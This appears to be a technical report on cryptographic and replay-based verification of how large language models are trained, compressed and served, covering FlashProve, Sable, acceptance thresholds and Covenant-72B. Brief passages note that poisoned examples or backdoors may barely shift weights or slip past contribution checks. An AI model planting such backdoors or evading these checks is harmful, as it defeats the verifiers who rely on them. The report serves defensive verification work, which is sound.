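If a developer spreads one run over several data centres, no single site holds the whole witness, the set of private values that a prover needs to build a proof. In the one-weight model, suppose site A has the example x = 3 with answer 9, which gives a gradient of −18, and site B has x = 1 with answer 7, which gives −10. The average is −14, so the weight moves from 2 to 2.14. Each site can prove its own gradient, but someone also has to prove that the update used the average of the two committed values. Recursion can then combine the three proofs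 into one. Each site has to keep its own records, and if any site loses them, the verifier could reject the whole run.

Some methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites average their weights, which greatly reduces communication between them. The record then splits into one chain per site, and the chains merge each time the weights are averaged. A network tap between the sites would capture only the averaging, so every site would need its own monitor. The sites may also use different types of chip, and the proof program would need rounding rules for each type.

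### Compressing the weights

Most weights are 16-bit or 32-bit numbers at the end of training. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. In a 4-bit format with a scale of 0.5, the trained weight 2.18 becomes the whole number 4, which stands for 2.0. This rounding undoes the training step in the one-weight model. Quantization also changes the hash of the weights, so a proof about the trained weights does not cover the served ones.

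The missing link is fairly easy to prove. For rounding to the nearest value, the developer has to show that each weight's error is at most half the scale. Here the error is 0.18, and half the scale is 0.25. Quantization needs only one check per weight, whereas training uses every weight of a dense model for every token. If one check takes about as much work as one multiplication and addition in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, checking all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would require 3.6×10^13 constraints. At their assumed speed, that would take about ten hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost roughly $20,000. The proof would also have to cover the hashing of both sets of weights, to connect them to C₂ and C₃.

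Real quantization methods are often more complicated. They may use sample text to choose the scales, or rotate the weights by a random matrix first, so the developer has to commit to the text and the random seed as well. The rounding rule also has to be exact. If it allowed rounding to either neighbouring value, the developer could choose between them for every weight in a way that changes the model's behaviour.

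For a model with public weights, nobody needs a cryptographic proof of this step. Solberg converts the original weights with a deterministic program, so anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the commitment. The proofs of inference do not refer to the original weights.

### FlashProve

The last link shows that the weights behind C₃ produced a particular reply. This is useful even when the developer is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some of them were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version, by a rough measure of how the model used tools. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. The bug prevented the servers from choosing the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters.

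In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves inference for mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes it as progress on zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that the prover can send as a single message. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the company worked with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to 4 bits. The procedure is as follows:

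1. The provider converts the model to integer arithmetic, with lookup tables for the nonlinear functions, and commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes.
2. The client downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes.
3. For each request, the provider runs the text through the integer model and proves that a selected token has the highest score at its position.
4. The client checks the proof, which is about 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens. This takes 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one thread.

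The proof hides the weights, but each commitment can serve only a limited number of requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to make a new commitment, and somebody has to confirm that it contains the same weights.

On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. A batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 3.7 minutes, so the proof will usually arrive well after the reply. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, proving one request costs about 0.8 cents. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds, making it more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable.

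Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison uses vLLM's speed at processing prompts. Generating a reply takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, because servers process a prompt's tokens together but generate a reply one token at a time. The overhead would therefore be smaller for a request with a long reply.

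By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text in the window. The researchers also tested proofs of every token in a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is expected because the model calculates scores for all positions in one pass.

FlashProve uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties. The team built a slow verifier on that basis. The fast C++ verifier agreed with the slow one on every test but has no formal guarantee of its own. The team also does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all describe the same system.

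Solberg's Sable takes a different approach to the same problem.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (16 billion weights used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (all weights used) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | 110 tokens per second on an H100 | 44 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000, for 4,096 tokens |
| Overhead | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
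| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checks random choice of tokens | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines, since Solberg compares Sable with its own serving software. About 20,000 of Sable's proofs would be enough to reveal a model's weights, so it suits open-weight models. A developer with secret weights would prefer FlashProve, but cannot yet use it to prove reinforcement learning because FlashProve does not check random choices. If it could check them at the same speed, proving a trillion generated tokens would take 2.5 million GPU-hours, about a tenth of the estimated GPU time for Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training, though most verifiers would check only a sample.

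*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also aims to cover inference from end to end, a wider claim than FlashProve's default proof of one token. The researchers are mostly from the company Lagrange Labs, and they include Pappas, who helped to build Kaizen for proofs of training. According to Infobae, the start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable also relies on integer arithmetic and labels its results as alpha.

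### Why none of the 192 replies matched

The FlashProve team compared every token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choice. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched at every token. This does not mean that the integer model works badly or that anyone swapped the model.

The two versions round differently, so they can pick different tokens when the top scores are nearly equal. If the floating-point model gives "large" 8.13 and "big" 8.11, and the integer model gives them 8.12 and 8.13, the top choice changes from "large" to "big". Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another.

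Longer replies are less likely to match in full because any token can differ. If each token differs independently with a probability of 6.8 per cent, a 100-token reply matches in full with probability 0.932^100, or about 0.09 per cent. The expected number of full matches among 192 such replies is 0.17. Models may predict their own replies more accurately than the encyclopaedia text used to measure those rates, but even if each token differed with a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected number of full matches among 192 replies of 500 tokens would be about one.

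Ordinary compression has a similar effect. In Solberg's tests of two Qwen3 models, versions compressed to a common 8-bit floating-point format matched the 16-bit originals at about 95 per cent of positions, and performed almost as well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An exact match is therefore a very strict test of whether two models behave alike.

FlashProve therefore offers a looser check that accepts some tokens other than the top choice. Ticong warns that passing this check does not show how the provider generated the text. If two tokens were acceptable at 10 per cent of positions, a provider could choose freely between them about 100 times in a 1,000-token reply, enough to influence the wording or hide a short message.

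The provider could instead serve the integer model, so that the proof and the reply come from the same calculation. Solberg built software to do this for Qwen2.5-32B. With one request at a time, it generated text slightly faster than a standard program running the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79 per cent of that program's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. The integer model's perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher than the original's. On the two Qwen3 models, the general knowledge and mathematics scores fell by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. A developer might accept that loss for some customers, but probably not for a whole flagship service.

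*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving ordinary serving unchanged and proving random parts of the floating-point calculation, with a rounding tolerance for each operation. The method is also meant to hide the provider's secret instructions and the model's hidden reasoning, which commercial services often include. No honest calculation failed in calibration tests on five models, which is encouraging, but these tests do not show how much a dishonest provider could change while staying within the tolerances.

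A verifier who has the weights can use checks that need far fewer resources. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests. Solberg notes that its guarantee is statistical and that the verifier needs the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full cryptographic proofs with sampling. An inspector in a sealed facility could use a method that requires the weights, but an ordinary customer of a closed model could not.

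### When one stage has no proof

FlashProve's test with Maverick covers only the last step in the chain. Its proofs show that replies come from the model behind a commitment, but not how that model was trained. This can still be useful. Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l'identité des modèles d'IA* mentions independent evaluators, who need to know that the model they tested is the one on sale. If the replies they tested and the replies customers get verify against the same commitment, they come from the same weights. As Ticong points out, the client also needs to get the commitment from someone other than the provider. A verifier who had checked the training could publish it.

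A gap elsewhere in the chain has different effects, depending on where it is.

| Stage without a proof | What the other proofs still establish | What they no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The later stages started from C₀ and led to the served model | Which data and how much compute produced C₀ |
| Reinforcement learning | The run behind C₁ was correct, and replies come from a compressed version of C₂ | That C₂ has any connection with C₁ |
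| A teacher's training | The student's own steps and data | A maximum for total compute, or that no forbidden data played a part |
| Quantization | The history of C₂, and that replies come from C₃ | That C₃ is a version of C₂ |
| Inference | The history of C₃ | That users receive replies from C₃ |

If a stage in the middle is unproven, the served model may have nothing to do with the proven training. Without a proof of the reinforcement learning, for example, the developer could honestly complete pre-training and the training on examples, commit to the resulting weights as C₁, and then declare an unrelated model as C₂. Every other proof would still pass.

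The developer could rule out a wholesale swap by proving that the weights behind C₁ and C₂ are close together. This takes about one subtraction and one multiplication per weight. On the scale that Jia and colleagues used, two independently trained models are at a distance of about 1, so a distance of 0.05 would be strong evidence that C₂ came from C₁. The pre-training proof would then again provide evidence about the served model, including a minimum for the compute behind it. But a small distance does not limit what the model learned between C₁ and C₂, because training on a few hundred poisoned examples may move the weights very little.

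## What a flagship demonstration would have to show

There is no agreed test for deciding whether a developer has proved how it trained its flagship model. The acceptance test in the table is this report's own, built from the mechanisms described so far. Its thresholds are judgements, and a regulator enforcing a particular rule could reasonably choose others.

| Condition | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
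| Exact claim | The developer states the claim as a relation between named commitments, so that two verifiers with the same evidence would reach the same verdict | Necessary |
| Early commitments | A public log outside the developer's control shows the commitments to the data, procedure and starting weights before the first step, and any change before the first step it affects | Necessary |
| Coverage | The verifier can challenge steps that account for at least 90% of the compute between random weights and the served model | Necessary |
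| Detection | If 0.1% of the steps are false, the verifier has at least a 95% chance of finding one | Necessary |
| Arithmetic | Checked steps reproduce the recorded weights to the last bit, apart from hardware errors that the developer can trace to one operation | Necessary |
| Outside verifier | An organisation outside the developer's control picks the challenges, has caught planted errors, and can publish a rejection | Necessary |
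| Served model | In a random sample of 300 replies to ordinary accounts, every reply matches the final commitment | Necessary for a flagship |
| Physical evidence | A device outside the developer's control recorded the cluster's activity for at least 95% of the run | Necessary for a compute limit, otherwise desirable |
| Confidentiality | The verifier publishes a list of everything it learned, and the weights never leave the developer or a sealed site | Desirable |
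| Overhead | Training takes at most 10% longer, and checking costs at most 5% of the run | Desirable |

### Why the thresholds are where they are

Because of the weaknesses of Proof-of-Learning, Akgül and colleagues want trainers to commit to the data and the course of training in advance. This stops a developer from fitting its account of the run to the result. But the date of a commitment does not show that training came after it. A developer could finish a run in secret, publish the commitments, and then release the training record on a plausible schedule.

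The verifier can prevent this by adding its own random number to the seed that fixes the starting weights and the data order. Every checkpoint then depends on a number that nobody knew when the developer committed to the data. The genesis proof designed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has a similar effect, because the verifier picks the data for the first step.

Coverage counts the steps that the verifier could have checked, whether or not it did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe pre-training as still the largest block of training compute, but it can fall well short of 90 per cent. If reinforcement learning took 30 per cent of a model's compute, even a perfect proof of its pre-training would fail, because it could cover at most 70 per cent. The 10 per cent allowance leaves room for late adjustments, such as a short round of fine-tuning before release. The developer would still have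 to prove that these adjustments moved the weights only slightly; otherwise it could swap in an unrelated model.

About 3,000 random checks are enough to meet the detection threshold if every check of a false step exposes it. If a check exposes a false step only with probability d, and a share f of the steps is false, n checks find one with probability

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

In the sampled proofs described earlier, checking 4,605 entries has a 37 per cent chance of revealing an error that affects one entry in 10,000. With d = 0.37 and f = 0.001, checking 3,000 steps would succeed only 67 per cent of the time. The verifier would need to check about 8,100 steps to succeed 95 per cent of the time.

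This threshold suits claims about where a model came from or the minimum compute behind it, but it is far too loose for claims that something was absent from training. In a run as long as Llama 3.1 405B's, 0.1 per cent of the steps would process about 16 billion tokens.

The arithmetic condition is strict because small shifts within a tolerance can add up. A developer who trains and serves a fixed-point model could meet the condition with a fixed-point proof.

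A verifier that has never rejected a record may be unable to do so, so a third party should test it before the real audit with a mixture of genuine records and records with planted errors. If 40 records each have 0.1 per cent of their steps altered, a verifier that just meets the threshold should miss about two. The share of genuine records it rejects would show how often it rejects an honest developer.

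If 300 replies from the served model all match the committed weights, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of all replies come from those weights. The verifier has to collect the replies through ordinary accounts, because a provider could otherwise reserve the proven model for customers it recognised as inspectors. FlashProve could check the replies if the provider served the integer version of its model.

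### Disputed conditions

There is a good case for accepting hardware attestation on its own. An attested run would cover every step, while replay and sampled proofs leave most steps unchecked. It could also keep the weights secret. The 10 to 13 per cent slowdown measured on a B200 server is close to the threshold. A start-up that rents its machines cannot tamper with them physically, so its customers might reasonably accept a certificate from the cloud provider.

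If a developer with the chips in its own buildings extracted a signing key, it could sign a false record of an entire run as easily as a false record of one step. With random checks, by contrast, the chance of detection rises with the amount of cheating. Attestation alone should therefore fail the test when the developer has physical access to the hardware. It could pass if the verifier also replayed enough steps to meet the detection threshold, but most of the assurance would then come from the replay. The attested hardware would mainly keep the weights private.

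Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider independent evidence from the network essential, because a developer could otherwise commit to computations that never took place. This requirement seems too strict for a claim about a model's origin, because somebody must have computed any recorded step that has the correct result, and random checks can find steps with wrong results.

To verify a limit on compute, the verifier also has to know what else the cluster was doing. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes protocols for checking whether a data centre's work is "compartmental", a property that it argues inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. Under these protocols, developers could keep serving customers without revealing confidential information. If the method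 works, it would complement a proof of training, which cannot rule out a second run.

Low overhead and confidentiality will strongly affect whether developers use a scheme, but neither is needed to establish the claim. A run that cost twice as much as usual could still pass, and so could one whose developer published everything. A proof that anyone can check is better than an audit by one organisation, but a competent and independent auditor is enough for a first demonstration.

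### Milestones

Smaller demonstrations could test most of these conditions long before a flagship run does.

| Milestone | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Floating-point backpropagation at 10^6 weights | A zero-knowledge proof of a full forward and backward pass, with every gradient identical to the GPU's |
| Complete run at 1 billion weights | An outside verifier checks the run from random weights to the final checkpoint and catches planted errors |
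| Multi-node run at 100 billion weights | The same, with network evidence that matches the replayed steps and a tested rule for hardware errors |
| Mixture-of-experts run | The same, with commitments to the routing decisions at every step |
| Reinforcement learning | The verifier can also challenge the generated answers and their scores |

Computing power is not the obstacle to the backpropagation proof. The matrix products in one training step of a million-weight model on a 128-token text take about 3.8×10^8 multiplications. At the rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume (90 constraints per multiplication and a million constraints per second), one GPU could prove them all in about ten hours without sampling, though attention would add to this. If the proof were impossible, replay could still meet the later milestones.

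A complete training run for a model with 1 billion weights is also affordable. Training on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^20 operations, or 83 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. At $3 an hour, that is about $250. The verifier could replay the whole run as well as a sample, to find out exactly what the sample missed.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2×10^24 operations, or 34 days on 1,024 H100s. At the estimated error rates, 8 to 83 silent hardware errors would occur during the run, enough to test whether the verifier can distinguish them from cheating.

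Network evidence is the harder part of this milestone. A monitoring device would have to hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second or more. The verifier would also have to match that traffic to the recorded tensors, although much of it consists of half-finished sums that never appear in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest three solutions:

- a modified version of Nvidia's communication software with a documented format;
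- a small signed program that gives the monitor a standardised copy of each message;
- an official "verifiable" mode from Nvidia.

Mixture-of-experts models make the matching even harder, because the traffic pattern depends on where the router sends each token. The committed procedure must also include any penalties the developer uses to spread tokens evenly among the experts.

For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks that a fixed program can score. The developer then doesn't have to prove how it trained a separate reward model. Such tasks are also an important type of training, since developers use them to improve reasoning.

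### How published systems fare

No published system meets all the conditions. The table lists the ones each system would fail even if size did not matter, except for the link to the served model, which they all lack.

| Work | Largest test | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Language model with 2 billion weights | Outside verifier, overhead |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier with 10 million weights | Overhead, and arithmetic if the developer trains in floating point |
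| Srivastava and colleagues | Small image classifier and fine-tuning of GPT-2 | Overhead, since the auditor repeats the training |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step on a model with 13 billion weights | Coverage, overhead |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | Coverage, overhead |
| Aguirre and Millet | Fine-tuning on a rented server | Coverage, outside verifier |
| Liang and colleagues | Estimates for scoring a model with 13 billion weights | Exact claim, since the proof covers no training |
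| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None, apart from timings of components | No completed run to judge |

Liu and Sharma come closest to the milestone, with a model of 1 billion weights. A verifier can replay any step, and checking 1 per cent of a million-step run would easily meet the detection threshold. They also tried to defeat their own fingerprint by changing a model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint the same. The system detected all the attempts they report, but they ran this test only on a model with 100 million weights.

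There are two reasons not to count the milestone as met. Liu and Sharma measured their overheads over 100 million tokens of training, which is far too little to train a model of that size. Their formal guarantees also assume a cryptographically secure link, such as a zero-knowledge virtual machine, between the program that records the training and the one that attests to it. The version they timed, with its 19 per cent slowdown, relies on disguised code instead, so those guarantees don't apply to it.

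The zero-knowledge systems, by contrast, offer strong guarantees but cover very little training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. With 13 billion weights, the proof ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte chip. The review also lists the model size in Akgül and colleagues' tests as unreported, which is another reason for caution about their results.

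### Three invented announcements

Suppose three laboratories each announce a "proof of training" for a flagship model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B.

Alder publishes a SHA-256 hash of its final weights. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that Alder has handed over the same file. The hash provides no evidence about training, since a file of random numbers has a hash too.

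Birch runs its last round of fine-tuning, on 2 billion tokens, inside attested hardware. It publishes a certificate that links the data to the weights before and after the round. That would help a customer check whether this round used a particular dataset. But the round accounts for only about 0.013 per cent of the training compute, about 7,000 times less than the coverage threshold, and the certificate does not rule out that Birch stole the model it fine-tuned.

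Cedar says that its own staff replayed 10,000 of the run's million steps, chosen at random, and that every result matched exactly. A random sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of catching a run in which only 0.03 per cent of the steps are false. But Cedar's staff chose the steps, and no outsider knows whether they discarded any results that didn't match.

Cedar could fix much of this afterwards. If it has kept enough checkpoints, it could commit to the full record and let an outside verifier draw a new sample. But without commitments made before the run, it still could not pass the test until its next model.

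### Covenant-72B

Unlike most developers, the organisers of Covenant-72B could not trust the machines that trained their model, because they let strangers contribute computing power over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 4.8×10^23 operations. This is roughly a thousandth of the largest published estimate, which is for Grok 4, and a hundredth of the current minimum for frontier scale.

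In the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449*, Clark says that about 20 contributors with eight chips each trained Covenant-72B, for a total of about 160 chips, while a frontier model uses tens or hundreds of thousands. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

In each round, a contributor took the current model, trained it for 30 steps, and uploaded a compressed version of the change in its weights. A system called Gauntlet then decided which changes to use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. The main checks in the larger run were:

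1. A validator carried out quick checks on every contributor, such as whether its copy of the model was up to date.
2. For a few contributors, it applied the uploaded change and measured the model's loss on a small batch of data before and after.
3. It compared the improvement on the data assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other data. A contributor whose change helped more on the other data received a negative score, which discouraged people from copying each other's work.
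4. It combined the scores over many rounds into a ranking and selected the best contributors. Before averaging their changes, the system rescaled them so that no single one could dominate.

In the one-weight model, changing the weight from 2 to 2.18 reduces the loss from 9 to about 6.05, so the change scores 2.95 regardless of how the contributor produced it.

Gauntlet therefore measures only whether a contribution is useful. Lidin and colleagues chose this design so that contributors could use more data or better settings than the standard ones, which an exact replay would penalise. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) confirms that rewards depended only on an analysis of the compressed changes.

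This freedom is incompatible with a process proof. A contributor could train on undeclared text, and a change that inserted a backdoor might also reduce the loss. Lidin and colleagues admit that some malicious behaviour may escape detection, and that one bad contribution can enter the model before the validator lowers the sender's ranking. Covenant-72B fails the claim, detection and arithmetic conditions, although its organisers have published the final model and intermediate checkpoints.

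Replaying a sample of the contributions would have cost little. Each contributor processed about 12 million tokens per round, which one H100 could replay in about three and a half hours. Replaying 300 contributions, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching a run in which 1 per cent are false, would cost roughly $3,000. Meeting the 0.1 per cent threshold would cost about $32,000. But replaying them would have required contributors to record their exact data order and settings, use deterministic software, and save the optimizer's state, which stayed on their own machines.

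The run also shows why a commitment to the procedure must allow changes. When fewer people took part than expected, the organisers held the step size constant for 13,500 steps to reach their target amount of data. Later, when progress stalled, they reduced the size of the shared updates. A rule that froze every setting in advance would have prevented both adjustments. Publishing each change before it takes effect would keep the run auditable.

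### A forecasting question

One question to forecast is whether a leading developer will pass the acceptance test for a frontier-scale flagship model by 31 December 2029.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away. The deadline is roughly half a year after that.

The question resolves as follows:

- The source is a signed public report from the outside verifier, dated on or before the deadline. The developer's own announcement does not count.
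- A leading developer is one of the top five on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities when the report appears.
- The model must have been the developer's flagship at some point in the 90 days before the report.
- Epoch AI's published estimates on the date of the report determine the threshold for frontier scale. If Epoch has no estimate for the model itself, the minimum compute established by the proof counts.
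- If somebody publishes a working forgery within six months of the report, the demonstration counts as a failure.

The highest level that any developer reaches determines the result.

| Level | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | A leading developer's frontier-scale flagship meets every necessary condition | 1 |
| Frontier-scale success | Any developer's frontier-scale run meets every necessary condition except the link to a served model | 0.5 |
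| Success below the frontier | A complete run of at least 10^24 operations meets those same conditions | 0.25 |
| No success | Anything else, including a certified score, a proof of inference or an attested fine-tune | 0 |

For the two partial levels, coverage extends from the random initial weights to the final checkpoint of the proven run, because there may be no served model.

There may be few candidates. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that by 2030 about 11 notable models a year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, with 3 to 56 across its scenarios. In its middle scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year. If published estimates kept up with that growth, the threshold would rise several hundredfold by the deadline. If developers keep their figures secret, the threshold could stay at 5×10^25 operations, which would make the question's requirements much easier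 to meet.

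## When a demonstration could come

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made the most specific forecasts when they published their design in June 2026. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, by mid-2029. They think the alternative, purpose-built verification chips, would take six to ten years, until 2032 to 2036.

The 36-month estimate assumes coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. Three of these are critical: proving backpropagation in a GPU's own arithmetic, making attention deterministic with less than a 5 per cent slowdown, and matching tensors to network traffic. The last two are engineering problems with measurable targets, but the first might be impossible. Even if all goes well, the proof of concept would cover only dense pre-training, and a developer would still have to use it on a real run.

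The chip estimate covers the whole cycle from writing a specification to installing the finished chips across a cluster. Open designs would take even longer because several countries would have to agree on them. Both forecasts come from researchers who argue for the faster route, so the gap between the forecasts warrants some caution.

Their own route also depends partly on new hardware, because the network monitor has to hash about 50 gigabytes of traffic per second. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash about 10 gigabytes per second, and they expect about 40 from its successor. Programmable chips could hash faster without a new chip design, but nobody has yet built an open, formally verified device of this kind.

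Independent forecasts are vaguer or concern easier tasks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, hosted by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. It describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years", but treats evidence about training as a direction for future research and gives no date for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to five years for one way of checking inference, and warns that a robust version might need new hardware. The five-year forecast in *Verification for International AI Governance* covers rules on data-centre computing in general.

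The shortest estimate, around a year, is for measures that restrict training without proving anything about it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could introduce frequent memory wipes and recomputation of outputs in that time.

### How long complete proofs would take

A simple model gives a rough date for zero-knowledge proofs that cover every operation in a run. If the overhead is R today, the target is r, and the overhead falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

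t = ln(R / r) / ln g

The estimate from the governance literature is R = 5×10^5. A developer might accept a 5 per cent overhead, so r is 0.05 and the overhead has to fall by a factor of 10^7.

| Yearly improvement | Years needed | Date, starting from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14.7 | Mid-2041 |
| 4-fold | 11.6 | Mid-2038 |
| 10-fold | 7 | Late 2033 |

Progress on inference proofs suggests which rate is realistic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists zkLLM, a system from 2024, as taking 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the chip could run that pass in about 0.43 seconds, so the overhead was roughly 1,900 times the running time. FlashProve reduced the overhead to between 70 and 95 times in November 2026. That is a 20- to 27-fold improvement in two to two and a half years, or about three-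 to fivefold a year.

This is only one comparison, between systems that prove slightly different things, and proofs of training may not improve as quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also found that speeding up one component often makes the whole proof only slightly faster. One design sped up the sumcheck part of a proof eightfold, but the complete proof became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. When the researchers made four successive changes to zkLLM's software, its proving time fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

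The starting overhead is uncertain too. In their own tests, proving a LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it. If full training had an overhead of 11,100 times and proving became four times as efficient each year, overhead would reach 5 per cent in 8.9 years instead of 11.6. Complete proofs at that overhead therefore look unlikely before the mid-2030s unless progress speeds up considerably.

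### What sampling changes

With sampling, the prover pays for a fixed number of checks instead of checking the whole run. The acceptance test in the previous section needs about 3,000 random checks, with a suggested spending limit of 5 per cent of the run's cost. The table applies these figures to a $100 million run with 100,000 steps, assuming that every check of a false step exposes it.

| Method | Cost of checking | Improvement needed to reach $5 million | Years at 3-fold improvement | Years at 10-fold improvement |
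|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | $50 trillion | 10 million-fold | 14.7 | 7 |
| 3,000 sampled proofs, batches of 4 million tokens | $2.4 billion | 480-fold | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 sampled proofs, batches of 2,048 tokens | $42 million | 8.4-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Replay of 3,000 steps | $3 million | None | 0 | 0 |

Sampling closes most of the gap, but zero-knowledge proofs of full steps with realistic batches would still take far too much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to reduce the equations for each multiplication and addition from about 90 to between 30 and 50. The rounding-tolerant version of Freivalds' check could reduce the computation by another factor of 10 to 100. If these savings multiplied, the total reduction would be 18- to 300-fold, still short of the 480-fold reduction needed. Training in 8-bit integers would allow the ordinary Freivalds check, but Peigné-Lefebvre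 and colleagues know of no frontier model that trains entirely this way.

The first large demonstration will probably use replay at a sealed site, because replay already takes little enough computation to be practical. Zero-knowledge proofs will probably replace the site later if they become practical too. Using replay makes an early demonstration more likely because it doesn't require a proof of backpropagation.

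Recording a run for later checks can still slow it down. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results during training and later repeats a sample of the work in trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent, and with a 14-billion-weight model it needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. The review's roadmap places a version of this approach that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware in the medium term.

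### From a prototype to a production run

The method requires commitments made before training starts, so a developer has to adopt it by then. If a proof of concept were ready in June 2029, the developer would have six months to prepare its software, train a model, finish reinforcement learning and pass an audit before the forecasting question's deadline. A training run like Llama 3.1 405B's would take two of those months. Even at the small-batch estimate of 25 minutes per step on 16,384 GPUs, proving 3,000 steps would take another 52 days. A flagship that relied on sampled zero-knowledge proofs could hardly meet the deadline unless the proof of concept came earlier.

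Preparing the software is a substantial job. Developers write their training code in general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, and someone has to build a tool that converts it into the specification that the proof program reads. An error in this tool would make honest developers fail, though it would not let a cheat pass. Each type of chip also needs its own rounding rules, so a method that works on today's hardware may need more work before the next flagship run.

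Few people are working on these problems. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a grant for one researcher on the sampling project, at about $8,000 a month for four to twelve months. The researcher will design and formalise protocols, starting with limits on pre-training compute, while a separate team builds prototypes. According to the proposal, the most likely failure is that the researcher finds only secure protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that attackers can defeat. More money and staff could speed up the engineering considerably but would not remove that risk.

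#### Growth in training compute

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use 125 times as much compute in three years. The price of a complete proof would rise in proportion, but the price of a sampled proof would rise much more slowly. That growth in compute could come from about 11 times as many weights and 11 times as much data, with the model's depth and width each growing 2.2-fold. With the same batch size, the sampled calculations in one step would then grow only about fivefold, so checking would take a much smaller share of the budget.

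Larger runs are also harder because they use more chips, which produce more silent errors and more network traffic, and the developer has to keep every chip deterministic. The threshold for frontier scale may rise during a project, so a run that qualified at the start may no longer qualify when it finishes.

#### Reinforcement learning

The shift towards reinforcement learning probably delays a flagship demonstration more than growth does, because a proof of pre-training alone may no longer meet the coverage condition. Researchers could work on proofs for both stages in parallel. If they start on reinforcement learning only after the pre-training version works in 2029, few flagship models will be eligible that year.

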